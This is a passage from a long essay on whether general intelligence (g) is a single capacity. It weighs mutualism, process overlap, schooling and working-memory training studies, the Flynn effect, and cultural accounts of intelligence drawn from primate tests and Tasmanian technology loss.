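Here x₁ and x₂ are the current levels of the two abilities, a₁ sets how fast the first one grows, K₁ is the level it would reach without help, and m is how strongly the second ability helps it. The first part of the equation describes an ability that grows quickly and then levels off at K₁. The second part adds growth that depends on the other ability. The equation for x₂ has the same form with the labels exchanged, and the full model includes a helping term for every other ability.

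Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + m x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are a child's reading and vocabulary scores, K₁ and K₂ are the limits each score would reach without help from the other, and m is the strength of that help. Suppose m is 0.25 and Clara's limits are 10 in reading and 5 in vocabulary. She ends up with 12 in reading (10 plus a quarter of 8) and 8 in vocabulary (5 plus a quarter of 12). Daniel's reading limit is also 10, but his vocabulary limit is 12.5. He ends up with 14 in reading and 16 in vocabulary, so he reads better than Clara only because his vocabulary is better. Across many children whose two limits were equally variable and unrelated, reading and vocabulary would correlate at 2m/(1 + m²), or about 0.47.

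Someone can accept mutualism without accepting the product view, because the limits could be innate. But the model produces g in the scores without including a general capacity. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom conclude in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) that if the model is right, g is an index with no causal role, and looking for its genes or its place in the brain is useless. In a passage that Serpico quotes, they compare g with health, which has no specific location in the body.

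Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed Thomson's idea differently in their process overlap theory of 2016. They distinguish processes that handle a particular kind of material, such as words or shapes, from executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Most hard tests require some executive processes, so tests overlap most in these. Executive processes also act as a bottleneck. Suppose a problem has a verbal side and an executive side, and someone must cope with both to solve it. If their chance is 90 per cent on the verbal side and 50 per cent on the executive side, their chance of solving the problem is 45 per cent. Perfect verbal skill would raise that only to 50 per cent. Weak executive processes therefore lower scores on all kinds of tests, which would explain why tests tend to correlate more strongly among less able people.

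Kovacs and Conway's theory is closer to Spearman's than Thomson's is, since someone who holds the faculty view could say that executive processes are the general capacity. Kovacs and Conway reply that there are several such processes and that different tests use different combinations of them, so g is a summary of many things, as it is in Thomson's theory.

### Evidence beyond the correlations

These models can all produce much the same table of correlations, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of online research notes, suggests plotting each person's scores as a point, with one dimension for each test. If two factors determined people's results on ten tests, everyone's scores, apart from random error, would lie on a flat plane in ten-dimensional space. Thomson's model has many more elements than tests, so it imposes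 no such restriction. The notes propose this as a research idea and report no results.

Studies of development provide a more direct test. If mutualism is right, a young person who is ahead in one ability should later gain more in another. Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported in 2017 that, among 785 people aged roughly 14 to 25, those with larger vocabularies at the start improved more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the results better than one in which a general factor drove both abilities, and the team later found similar effects in children of about six to eight. This is the best evidence for mutualism, but it is observational, so an unmeasured factor, such as a good school, could have helped with both abilities. An experiment that improved one ability and then measured the others would be more convincing, which is one reason the effects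 of schooling and training matter to this dispute.

Genetic studies are harder to interpret. Serpico cites estimates that genetic differences account for 50 to 80 per cent of the variation in IQ within the populations studied. These estimates fit every model discussed here, since genes could affect a general capacity, Thomson's bonds or the limits in the mutualism equations. Attempts to find individual genes with noticeable effects on normal intelligence mostly failed, and larger surveys of the genome have since found many variants with tiny effects.

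In 2021, Javier de la Fuente and colleagues reported a result more favourable to Spearman. A general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58 per cent of the genetic variation in seven mental tests, though only 9 per cent in one of them. Much of the genetic influence on different abilities is therefore shared, but this does not require a single capacity. If mutualism is right, a gene that at first helped only with vocabulary would eventually help with reasoning too. Choice of partner can also link genes that do unrelated things. Thomson describes Bronson Price's argument that if people choose partners for their overall merit, a strength in one parent will tend to be paired with a different strength in the other, and their children will inherit both. Van der Maas and colleagues still go too far in arguing against looking for genes, because a gene that protects the heart affects health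 and is useful to find even if health is only an index.

Researchers have found many brain features that correlate with test scores, but none that could plausibly be g. Among 29,000 people in the UK Biobank study, Simon Cox and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.28 between general intelligence and total brain volume. Sternberg and Kaufman describe two studies in which IQ correlated at about 0.4 with the speed of nerve signals in the arm, but a later study failed to replicate the result. They also describe brain scans in which people with higher scores used less glucose while solving reasoning puzzles. People who had practised the computer game Tetris also used less glucose while playing it than people who had not, so lower glucose use may be a result of skill rather than a sign of an efficient faculty.

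One well-known theory, which Akbay discusses, attributes intelligence to a network of areas in the parietal and frontal lobes. Such a network fits process overlap theory well, but a general capacity could also be spread across several areas. As of 2026, research on development, genes and brains has given little support to Spearman's idea of a mental energy and has not settled which model should replace it. A general capacity could still be one of several causes of the correlations.

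### What g predicts

Defenders of g can point out that it has been extremely useful despite disputes about its nature. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), written for the centenary of Spearman's paper, calls research on mental abilities one of the few branches of psychology whose findings have held up over time. In a study of more than 70,000 English children, Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) found a correlation of 0.81 between general intelligence at 11 and overall performance in national exams at 16. Tests of general mental ability correlate less strongly with job performance, though they are still useful to employers. For years psychologists quoted a correlation of 0.51, but Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) reduced it to 0.31 after finding that earlier researchers had overcorrected their figures.

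Scores are also stable over a lifetime. In another study, Deary and colleagues (2013) gave a group of 90-year-olds in Scotland the same intelligence test they had taken at 11, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.54. This is one of the best demonstrations that something lasting lies behind test scores. Thomson, who doubted that it had to be a single thing, worked at Moray House in Edinburgh, where the test was developed.

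Akbay is less impressed by the predictions and makes the familiar objection that intelligence testing is circular. Test designers from Binet onwards wanted scores to agree with criteria such as teachers' assessments of their pupils, and a test built that way will naturally predict success at school. This is a fair criticism of the school results, but it is weaker against predictions about work, and it does not explain the stability.

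A measure can be predictive and stable without reflecting a single cause, though. A credit score predicts who will repay a loan and can stay much the same for years, but it is a weighted summary of someone's financial history. Because g is predictive and stable, it captures something important about people, and anyone who dismisses intelligence tests as meaningless has to explain those findings. But a total of many lasting abilities and advantages could be similarly predictive and stable.

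### Serpico on natural kinds

Serpico asks whether general intelligence is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature however people choose to classify things. Gold is a standard example, because all gold atoms have 79 protons and this explains much of how gold behaves. Categories in psychology are rarely so neat, so Serpico tries a looser account from the philosopher Richard Boyd, in which a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that usually occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. A member of the kind can lack some of these properties, so a tiger without stripes still counts as a tiger.

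For intelligence, the cluster would be people's performances on different tests and the mental processes behind them, and g would have to be the mechanism. Serpico argues that correlations cannot show that g is a mechanism, and that cognitive scientists disagree about whether it is more than a statistic. Two people can have the same low IQ for different reasons, such as a head injury and poor schooling, and can differ widely in what they do well. He therefore prefers to divide intelligence into specific processes and to leave open whether those are natural kinds. He compares g to the speed at which animals escape predators. Biologists can rank animals by escape speed, but they would do better to look for genes that affect the particular traits involved in running than for genes "for" escape speed.

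His case depends on the current evidence, as he recognises, and the discovery of a mechanism behind g would undermine it. His case also leaves much of the idea of intelligence intact. An antelope's escape speed is not a natural kind, but it is real, varies by degree, and affects which antelopes survive. If intelligence is like escape speed, some minds can have far more of it than others, but an engineer who wanted to increase it would have to work on the many things that contribute to it.

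### Differences between people and parts of a person

Even if Spearman was right that a single factor lies behind all the correlations, g describes how people differ and does not identify the parts of the mind. Factor analysis cannot detect anything that everyone has to the same degree. If everyone had an identical organ for general reasoning, it would not contribute to the differences between their scores, so no factor would correspond to it, even if nobody could solve any problem without it.

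A factor can also exist without a corresponding part. Suppose someone measures the acceleration, braking, comfort and reliability of a thousand cars. The scores will probably correlate, because manufacturers put better components of every kind into more expensive cars. Factor analysis will then produce a general factor of car quality, although no single component of a car corresponds to it. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) observe in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that psychology remains divided between those who study the general mechanisms of thought and those who study how individuals differ, and that each group needs the other's results.

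There is even less reason to expect g to apply to machines. The human correlations come from members of one species, who have similar brains and learn many of the same things in roughly the same order. The cause may be a shared capacity, overlapping processes or abilities that help each other grow, but a machine built differently need not have any of these. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic well but cannot define a word. Researchers have begun to run factor analyses on the scores of AI models, but a general factor in those scores would describe how the models differ from one another, and its causes could be quite different from those of the human factor.

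## Can schooling and practice raise general intelligence?

Correlations between test scores cannot settle whether people have a general mental capacity, but changing one ability and seeing whether others change too may help. If practising one kind of problem makes a child better at quite different kinds, which psychologists call transfer, something general has probably improved. Psychologists agree that people get better at what they practise, but they disagree about how far the improvement spreads, and whether years of school make people more intelligent or only better educated.

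### Sternberg's developing expertise

Robert Sternberg, one of the researchers behind the study of herbal medicine in Kenya, defends an unusually thorough version of the product view. His *Ability and Expertise* (1999) describes two boys, Billy with an IQ of 121 and Jimmy with an IQ of 94. Sternberg thinks the boys are at different stages in developing the expertise that IQ tests measure, whereas the traditional interpretation is that Billy was born with greater gifts. To do well on such a test, a child needs a good vocabulary, some experience of puzzles, a sense of what the question's writer wants, and the ability to budget time and stay calm.

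If Sternberg is right, ability tests and achievement tests measure the same kind of thing. A vocabulary or arithmetic test measures what pupils should have learned several years earlier, and even puzzles about abstract shapes use symbols that Western schools teach. People assume that ability causes marks because schools usually give ability tests first and use them to predict later marks, but Sternberg points out that one could just as well use marks to predict IQ. He expects the two to correlate because they require overlapping expertise, as marks in Spanish and Italian might, without either causing the other.

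Sternberg, Grigorenko and Ferrari (2004), in *Giftedness and Expertise*, divide developing expertise into five elements: metacognitive skills, such as planning and checking one's own thinking; learning skills, such as telling relevant information from irrelevant; thinking skills; knowledge; and motivation, which drives the rest. The elements reinforce one another, since learning produces knowledge, which makes further learning easier. They also depend on context. Sternberg once tested second-grade pupils whose school taught in English in the morning and Hebrew in the afternoon. He tested them in the afternoon, and they got every analogy problem wrong because they read the problems from right to left.

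In Tanzania, Sternberg's team tested children, taught them for 10 to 15 minutes how to do better, and tested them again. The two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.3, so a short lesson had changed the rankings a great deal. A child's improvement predicted performance on other mental tasks about four times as well as the first score did. This is good evidence that a low score can reflect unfamiliarity with tests. But it also suggests that some children gain more than others from the same lesson, and that those who gain more tend to do better on other mental tasks, which is roughly what someone who believes in a faculty for learning would expect.

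Sternberg and colleagues also suggest that schools partly create g by teaching many skills together. If children specialised from the start, some in language and others in mathematics or spatial work, a broad test might show no general factor. Nobody has run that experiment. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham (2019) found a general factor in almost all of 97 samples from 31 non-Western countries, so g does not depend on a Western upbringing, though schools elsewhere also teach many subjects together.

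One objection to Sternberg is that people with the same practice still reach different levels of skill. Brooke Macnamara and colleagues (2014) pooled studies of practice and found that practice accounted for roughly a quarter of the differences in performance at games such as chess, and about a fifth in music. Some of the remainder, but probably not all, is measurement error, because people misremember how many hours they practiced.

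Sternberg accepts that people differ in how fast they learn and in the level at which they stop improving. He describes that level as a limit "set by ability" to what a student can achieve with unlimited training. This is a large concession, because it treats ability as distinct from the expertise a student has developed. He adds that the differences come from genes and environments interacting in ways that nobody can yet measure, and that purposeful engagement matters more than any fixed capacity. His argument gives good reasons to doubt that an IQ score measures raw capacity, but it does not show that people have no such capacity.

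### What an extra year of school does

People with more schooling have higher IQs, but this could be because children who score well stay at school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets, covering 615,812 people. It used only studies designed to separate the effect of schooling from that of earlier ability.

Some of these studies compared people who had similar test scores in childhood but spent different lengths of time in education. Each extra year was associated with 1.2 more IQ points later in life. Other studies used changes in the law. In the 1960s, for example, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, but its municipalities made the change at different times, so researchers could compare otherwise similar young men when they reported for military service. They estimated a gain of 3.7 points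 per year of school. Studies of such reforms found an average gain of 2.1 points. A third group of studies compared children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school, who can be almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. These gave the largest estimate, 5.2 points. The average across all the studies was 3.4 points.

The reforms provide the most convincing causal evidence because the pupils did not choose to stay in school. But they mainly affected teenagers who would otherwise have left early, and another year might do less for someone heading to university anyway. The estimates based on cutoff dates need more caution. Schooling had a larger effect on tests of material that schools teach directly (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points), and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that checked whether these gains lasted into adulthood. *Assigned vs. observed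 relative age*, a 2026 school-entry study, again found an advantage for schooling over age. The youngest third-grade pupils outperformed the oldest second-grade pupils on every cognitive measure.

The gains from reforms showed no sign of fading in people as old as 71. Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion in a wider review, *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*. They think education raises the ability people reach by early adulthood and that people keep this advantage into old age, although education does little to slow their later decline.

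School raises IQ, but IQ is an average over many tests, so it would rise even if pupils had improved on only a few. Most studies in the 2018 analysis looked at particular tests, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not say whether g had risen. Ritchie, Bates and Deary had addressed that question directly in an earlier paper, *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015). They studied 1,091 people who took a set of ten tests at about 70, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test in Scotland at 11. If schooling raises a general capacity, people with more schooling should gain on all ten tests, and should gain most on those that depend most on g.

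Ritchie and colleagues compared three statistical models, all of which allowed for the score at age 11. In one, schooling affected the later tests only through g. In another, it affected g and also had extra effects on particular tests. In the third, which fitted best, schooling had no effect on g but directly improved scores on seven of the ten tests, most of all memory for a story. The three tests on which it did not improve scores all involved working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In one of them, people had to repeat a string of digits backwards.

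This is evidence against the idea that school strengthens a general faculty, but it is not decisive. All three models fitted the data well, and the best fitted only modestly better than the others. Most of these people had left school more than 50 years earlier, so a general benefit could have faded. The improvement was also fairly broad, covering seven varied tests out of ten. Psychologists call such effects "specific" because they do not follow the pattern of g, but a reader could easily take the word to mean that pupils had learned only a few tricks.

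What the result implies also depends on what g is. If g is a cause, schooling improved people's performance without changing the capacity behind it. If g is only a summary of many overlapping or interacting abilities, as Thomson and the defenders of mutualism think, there was no separate capacity for schooling to change.

Two studies from 2025 used changes in the school-leaving age to test whether schooling affects things other than IQ scores. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* examined people affected by a British law of 1972 that kept pupils at school until 16 instead of 15, and found no lasting difference in any measure of brain structure. This makes it less likely that an extra year of school enlarges a part of the brain responsible for intelligence, although people can presumably learn a great deal without changes that a scanner would detect. *Education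 Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* reports that schooling makes people better at finding their way in a video game. Few schools teach this, so the ability may transfer from other schoolwork, perhaps practice with maps and diagrams.

### A memory for digits but not for letters

In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on an undergraduate, S.F., who practised a single memory task for more than 230 hours over about a year and a half. He had average memory and intelligence for a student. He listened to random digits at one per second and tried to repeat them in order. Whenever he succeeded, the next list was one digit longer. He could repeat seven digits at first, as most people can, and 79 by the end of the practice.

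S.F. was a keen runner who had learned to hear groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates, and arranged the groups into larger ones. When the researchers gave him lists that he could not turn into running times, his performance fell almost to where it had started.

After three months of practice, they also tested him on letters, and his span dropped to about six consonants. If practice had enlarged a general memory store, his span for letters should have grown along with his span for digits. S.F. had instead learned to use his knowledge of running times to remember digits, which didn't help him with consonants.

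S.F.'s case shows that a person can improve enormously on a standard memory test while their underlying capacity stays about the same, though a single case cannot show how much other people would improve. Digit span is also part of many IQ tests, and anyone who saw only S.F.'s score on that part would have thought he was a prodigy.

### Training working memory

S.F.'s method suited only one kind of material, so perhaps he practised the wrong task. Some psychologists hoped that people could improve their reasoning by practising a task too varied and demanding for such tricks. They chose working memory tasks because people who do well on tests of working memory also tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence.

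*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), by Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues, used a task called the dual n-back. A person hears letters while watching a square appear in different places on a screen, and has to notice when the letter or the position matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. The number of steps increases as the person improves. Young adults practised for about half an hour a day over 8 to 19 sessions. They improved more than untrained people on tests of reasoning with patterns, and those who did more sessions gained more. Sternberg, who thinks fluid ability is as open to development as knowledge, called it "trainable to a significant and meaningful degree".

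Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, found several problems with this result. Jaeggi and colleagues had pooled four small studies, with groups of about 7 to 11 people. The studies used two reasoning tests and different time limits, and only two of the four showed transfer. The untrained groups were also given nothing to do between the tests, so the people who had trained may have scored higher because they expected to improve and tried harder.

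Redick and colleagues therefore ran a trial with a placebo. One group did 20 sessions of dual n-back, another did 20 sessions of an equally demanding visual search task that does not rely on working memory, and a third did no training. Everyone took 17 tests of reasoning, knowledge, memory and other abilities. Both trained groups became much better at the task they had practised, but the n-back group gained no advantage on any of the 17 tests. A 2017 trial, *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, also compared the training with a placebo and with no training, and found no convincing benefit even for other working memory tasks.

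Early meta-analyses disagreed. The Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence* describes two that found small to medium benefits for fluid intelligence and a third that challenged them. The broadest later meta-analysis, *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* by Melby-Lervag, Redick and Hulme, covers 145 comparisons from 87 publications. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises an analysis of 87 studies. Compared with people who did some other activity, trained people improved by about 0.8 standard deviations (equivalent to 12 points on an IQ scale) on the tasks they had practised or very similar ones, by 0.3 (4.5 points) on other tests of working memory, and by less than 0.1 (less than 1.5 points) on tests of reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic.

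*Training Working Memory for Two Years* describes a study that found no transfer to intelligence, so the short length of most programmes may not explain why they show none either. Most last only 10 or 12 hours, which is very little compared with a year of school. *Reliable gains?* (2015) concludes that many trials were too small to detect a modest benefit, though this is a better reason to distrust a single trial than an average over dozens. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a 2024 review of sports training, relies on an analysis that pooled earlier meta-analyses, and it too finds no support for wide transfer.

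*Far-Transfer Effects of Strategy-Based Working Memory Training* (Chan, Mueller and Masson, 2019) reports a small exception. Children aged 6 to 9 who were taught explicit strategies for remembering things, such as rehearsal, later did better than a control group on an unfamiliar problem-solving task. The study had only 64 children in four groups, so the result needs repeating. But it fits a suggestion in *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* (2022) that people in these experiments may acquire strategies, and that a strategy helps only with tasks it suits. Rehearsal suits almost anything a child has to keep in mind, unlike S.F.'s running times, which suited digits.

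These trials may not refute mutualism, which predicts that training working memory will eventually improve reasoning because the two help each other grow. If people learned only strategies for the n-back task, their working memory never improved much, so the trials did not fairly test that prediction. Mutualism also describes development over many years of childhood, and few trials follow anyone for that long.

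### The rise in test scores

Whole populations have gained far more on IQ tests than any training programme has produced. Publishers revise the tests every couple of decades and reset the average to 100, which hides the gain. In the 1980s James Flynn noticed that people who took both an old version and a new one usually scored higher on the old one, so average performance must have risen in between. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) reports an average gain of about three points a decade over the twentieth century, with three or four points on fluid tests and two on crystallised tests. More recently, scores have stalled or fallen in several rich countries, including Denmark and Finland.

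Genes cannot have changed fast enough to explain these changes in test scores. Sternberg and colleagues add that if fluid ability were a natural endowment and crystallised ability were what people made of it, schools and other social changes should have affected crystallised scores more, but fluid scores changed more. This is a strong argument against identifying fluid scores with inborn potential, but a weaker one against the faculty view in general, because better food and health could have strengthened a real capacity.

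But general intelligence probably did not rise as much as the scores did. Three points a decade is 30 points in a century, so the average person in 1900 would have had an IQ of about 70 by the standards of 2000. That is around the usual threshold for intellectual disability, but people in 1900 ran railways and parliaments. Some of the gain must be due to something narrower, such as familiarity with timed tests or the habit of sorting things into abstract categories.

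Researchers have tried to find out how much of the rise reflects a rise in g by checking whether scores rose most on the subtests that best reflect g. In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores of 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive versions of the same test between 1957 and 1999. Full-scale IQ rose by about three points a decade, but on eight of the eleven subtests the gain was larger or smaller than the subtest's link with g would predict. Scores rose more than expected on tasks such as arranging pictures into a story, and less on vocabulary and general information.

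The deviations were small to moderate, and the model that Giangrande and colleagues used to detect them did not fit the data especially well. Still, most earlier studies had reached the same conclusion. Some psychologists call such gains "hollow", meaning that people have improved at certain subtests without becoming more intelligent. Giangrande and colleagues reply that g is a statistic and should not be confused with intelligence. They point out that the harm done by iodine deficiency or a brain injury does not follow the pattern of g exactly either, and nobody calls that harm hollow. This is a fair reply to the claim that the gains do not matter, but it does not show that the gains are general.

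Oberleiter and colleagues discuss the possibility that people have become more specialised. They compare intelligence with the decathlon, in which good athletes tend to do well in all ten events. An athlete who concentrates on the javelin may raise her total score for a while, but her javelin results will be a poorer guide to how well she runs. If whole generations did something similar, scores could rise while the correlations between tests weakened. An earlier study of the Austrian population found this pattern, with correlations weakening by up to 7 per cent. Oberleiter and colleagues found no such weakening among 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016, but the group was too small and highly selected to settle the question. Their scores on one arithmetic subtest rose by 24 points a decade, probably more because of who applied for the jobs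 than because of any change in Austrians generally.

The Flynn effect is therefore best understood as a mixture of real gains in many kinds of thinking, some larger than others, and gains in test-taking skill. Nobody has worked out how much of the effect comes from each.

### Why weak transfer is awkward for both views

The evidence is about as clear as psychology gets that practicing one mental task does not raise general intelligence. If intelligence were a faculty that exercise strengthened, as people often assume when they recommend chess or Latin for training the mind, S.F.'s memory for letters should have improved, and people who spent weeks on the n-back task should have become better at reasoning.

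Weak transfer is also a problem for the product view. If practice produces skills as narrow as S.F.'s, it is not obvious how any number of them could add up to general intelligence. A person with ten thousand such skills would be helpless with any problem that fell outside them. Yet people cope with unfamiliar problems all the time, and those who cope well with one kind tend to cope well with others.

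Intelligence could still be a faculty if it does not grow with use. It might resemble adult height, which depends on genes, nutrition and childhood illness, but not on practice. Such a capacity would affect how fast people learn and how far they can go. It would explain why equal practice has unequal results, why training working memory fails to raise intelligence, and why people's rankings stay fairly stable over a lifetime. Defenders of this view must attribute most of the gains from schooling to knowledge and technique, and the 2015 study supports that reading. IQ scores, which schooling does raise, would then be a less direct measure of the faculty.

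The product view can still hold if some learned skills are useful almost everywhere. Reading is the clearest example. A girl who learns to read can then learn history, chemistry and the rules of bridge from books, without having strengthened a general power of mind. Arithmetic, reasoning about hypothetical cases, and checking one's own work have a similar reach. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob mention abstract thinking and self-control among the things schools may teach that could raise test scores. If this is right, a skill helps wherever its method applies and nowhere else, so S.F.'s 230 hours of practice taught him little of general use, while ten years at school teach a great deal. This version of the product view does not explain why some children acquire these methods so much faster than their classmates.

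A mixed view fits the evidence better than either view alone. People seem to differ in how easily they learn, for reasons that practice does not change much, and they also acquire methods that make them more capable across many subjects. Anna, who taught herself algebra in three weeks, may have had both advantages. To find out how much each contributed, researchers would have to watch her learn a subject in which none of her existing methods helped, and it is hard to think of such a subject.

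## How much of human intelligence lies in culture?

Even when Anna worked alone, she relied on the equals sign, the use of letters for unknown numbers and a textbook, all of which came from other people's work over centuries. Some researchers therefore extend the product view from individuals to whole societies. They argue that people solve hard problems mainly because they inherit languages, number systems, tools and methods that no individual could have invented, and that a single brain, however good, contributes much less than it seems to.

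### Methods that no individual invented

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of Robert Burke and William Wills, explorers who ran out of food in 1861 in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate nardoo, a fern that local people made into flour. They had ordinary human brains and a strong incentive to think, but they did not know the full method of preparing the fern. Their version probably left in an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and both men died.

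*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) repeats another of Henrich's examples, bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who skipped a step because the food no longer tasted bitter would slowly poison her family. The paper also argues that a population of fairly unintelligent people, inventing and selecting practices over generations, can produce things far more sophisticated than any genius could. Even the paper clip and the dinner fork developed through a series of worse versions.

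Some of the tools people inherit from their culture are mental. Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) studied the Pirahã of Brazil, whose language has no words for exact numbers. Pirahã speakers could match the number of objects in a row they could see, but they made mistakes when they had to match it from memory. Number words seem to be a technique for keeping an exact quantity in mind.

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn from others even the abilities they use to absorb culture, such as imitation and an understanding of other minds. Most researchers who emphasise culture assume that people are born with special abilities of this kind. Her model case is reading. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have built a part of the brain for it, yet literate adults have a patch of brain that responds specifically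 to written words.

Understanding other minds is a more controversial case. Deaf children who met in new schools in Nicaragua from the 1970s onwards created a sign language, which at first had few signs for thinking and knowing. As adults, the earliest signers did badly when tested on predicting what someone with a false belief would do. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that these signers improved after learning such signs from younger people. This is good evidence that language helps, but it does not show that people learn the whole ability. Some psychologists think infants already understand false beliefs, although attempts to repeat the main experiments have had mixed results.

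Heyes thinks that human genes provide unusual social tolerance, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and memory than chimpanzees have. This capacity for learning and memory is close to what a defender of the faculty view would call intelligence, so even a very thorough cultural theory allows for a faculty.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, young children should outperform apes at every kind of task. If humans are instead specialised for learning from one another, very young children should be ahead only in social tasks, because culture has not yet taught them much else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees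 and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two quantities. The other six covered communication, learning from a demonstration, and understanding what someone sees or intends.

| Average proportion correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
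| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to locate a reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, but they were about twice as successful on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised skills for taking part in culture, and that these skills make the rest of human thinking possible. But the children did better than the apes on three physical tasks that involved working out a cause without handling anything, so they also offered another interpretation, that humans may be good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be a broader faculty than a talent for social learning.

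Critics doubt that the comparison was fair. In a Los Angeles Times article, *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, the primatologist Frans de Waal pointed out that only the toddlers were tested by their own species. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) add in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that the children had grown up in families where people constantly point at things, while the apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres. The apes were also much older, at 3 to 21 years. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and reported that the children were shyer than the apes in the test situation, but that does not address the difference in experience with pointing.

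Upbringing seems to matter. Jamie Russell and colleagues (2011) gave tests of this kind to apes that people had raised in an environment rich in communication. These apes did better than apes raised in ordinary captivity, especially at communication, and scored much like the two-and-a-half-year-old children. This weakens the claim that toddlers have an inborn advantage. It is also evidence for the power of culture, since human company improved the performance of another species.

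The tie on the physical tasks is also open to doubt. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 monkeys performed largely as well as apes. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, tested three species of lemur, including mouse lemurs, whose brains are less than a two-hundredth the size of a chimpanzee's. The lemurs matched the apes overall on the social tasks but did worse on the physical ones, mostly those about space. Fichtel and colleagues suspect that the tasks about quantities and causes are not sensitive enough to reveal differences between species. A tie between children and chimpanzees on quantities and causes is therefore weak evidence of equal ability. Their tie on the spatial tasks, at 71 per cent each, is more informative, because lemurs and apes did score differently on those.

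The experiment gives some support to the idea that humans begin with an advantage in learning from others, but it provides little evidence about adults. By age ten, children are far ahead of any chimpanzee in physical reasoning as well. By then their brains have matured and they have been to school, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Lost technology in Tasmania

If culture holds much of what people call intelligence, a society could lose abilities without any change in its members' brains. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while mainland Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Excavations suggest that the islanders had lost some technology.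 At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools from after about 3,500 years ago.

Henrich's explanation is that Tasmania had too few people learning from one another. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or experiment, and a larger group is more likely to produce an exceptionally good one. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

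Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Δz is the change in average skill, N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. Suppose that α is eight times β for making fishing nets. Skill improves only if there are more than about 1,670 learners. A group of 4,000 would get better at making nets, while a group of 800, which is Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania, would gradually get worse. For an easier skill, with α only six times β, about 230 learners would be enough. A small population could therefore lose its nets while improving its stone tools, as Tasmanians apparently did.

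Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Studies of small societies suggest that people learn mostly from their parents, and the effect of population size disappears if everyone copies only a parent or only the majority. People can also make up for a shortage of good teachers by practising more. And if a group that used to catch 100 fish a day with nets now catches 90, it may accept the smaller catch or trade for other food rather than give up nets for something simpler.

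In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out that the original model allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only some of the time, skill changes more slowly, but the size at which a group starts to lose it stays the same. They also cite laboratory experiments. In one, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 people make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated skill. This shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't establish that it did in Tasmania. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) still describes the general link as highly debated.

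The dispute matters less to the question of intelligence than it may seem, because neither side suggests that Tasmanians had become less intelligent. Henrich assumes that innate abilities are the same everywhere, and his critics explain Tasmanian technology by practice, trade, and the time and effort that different tools require. If either side is right, a society's technology is a very poor guide to its members' brains.

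### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

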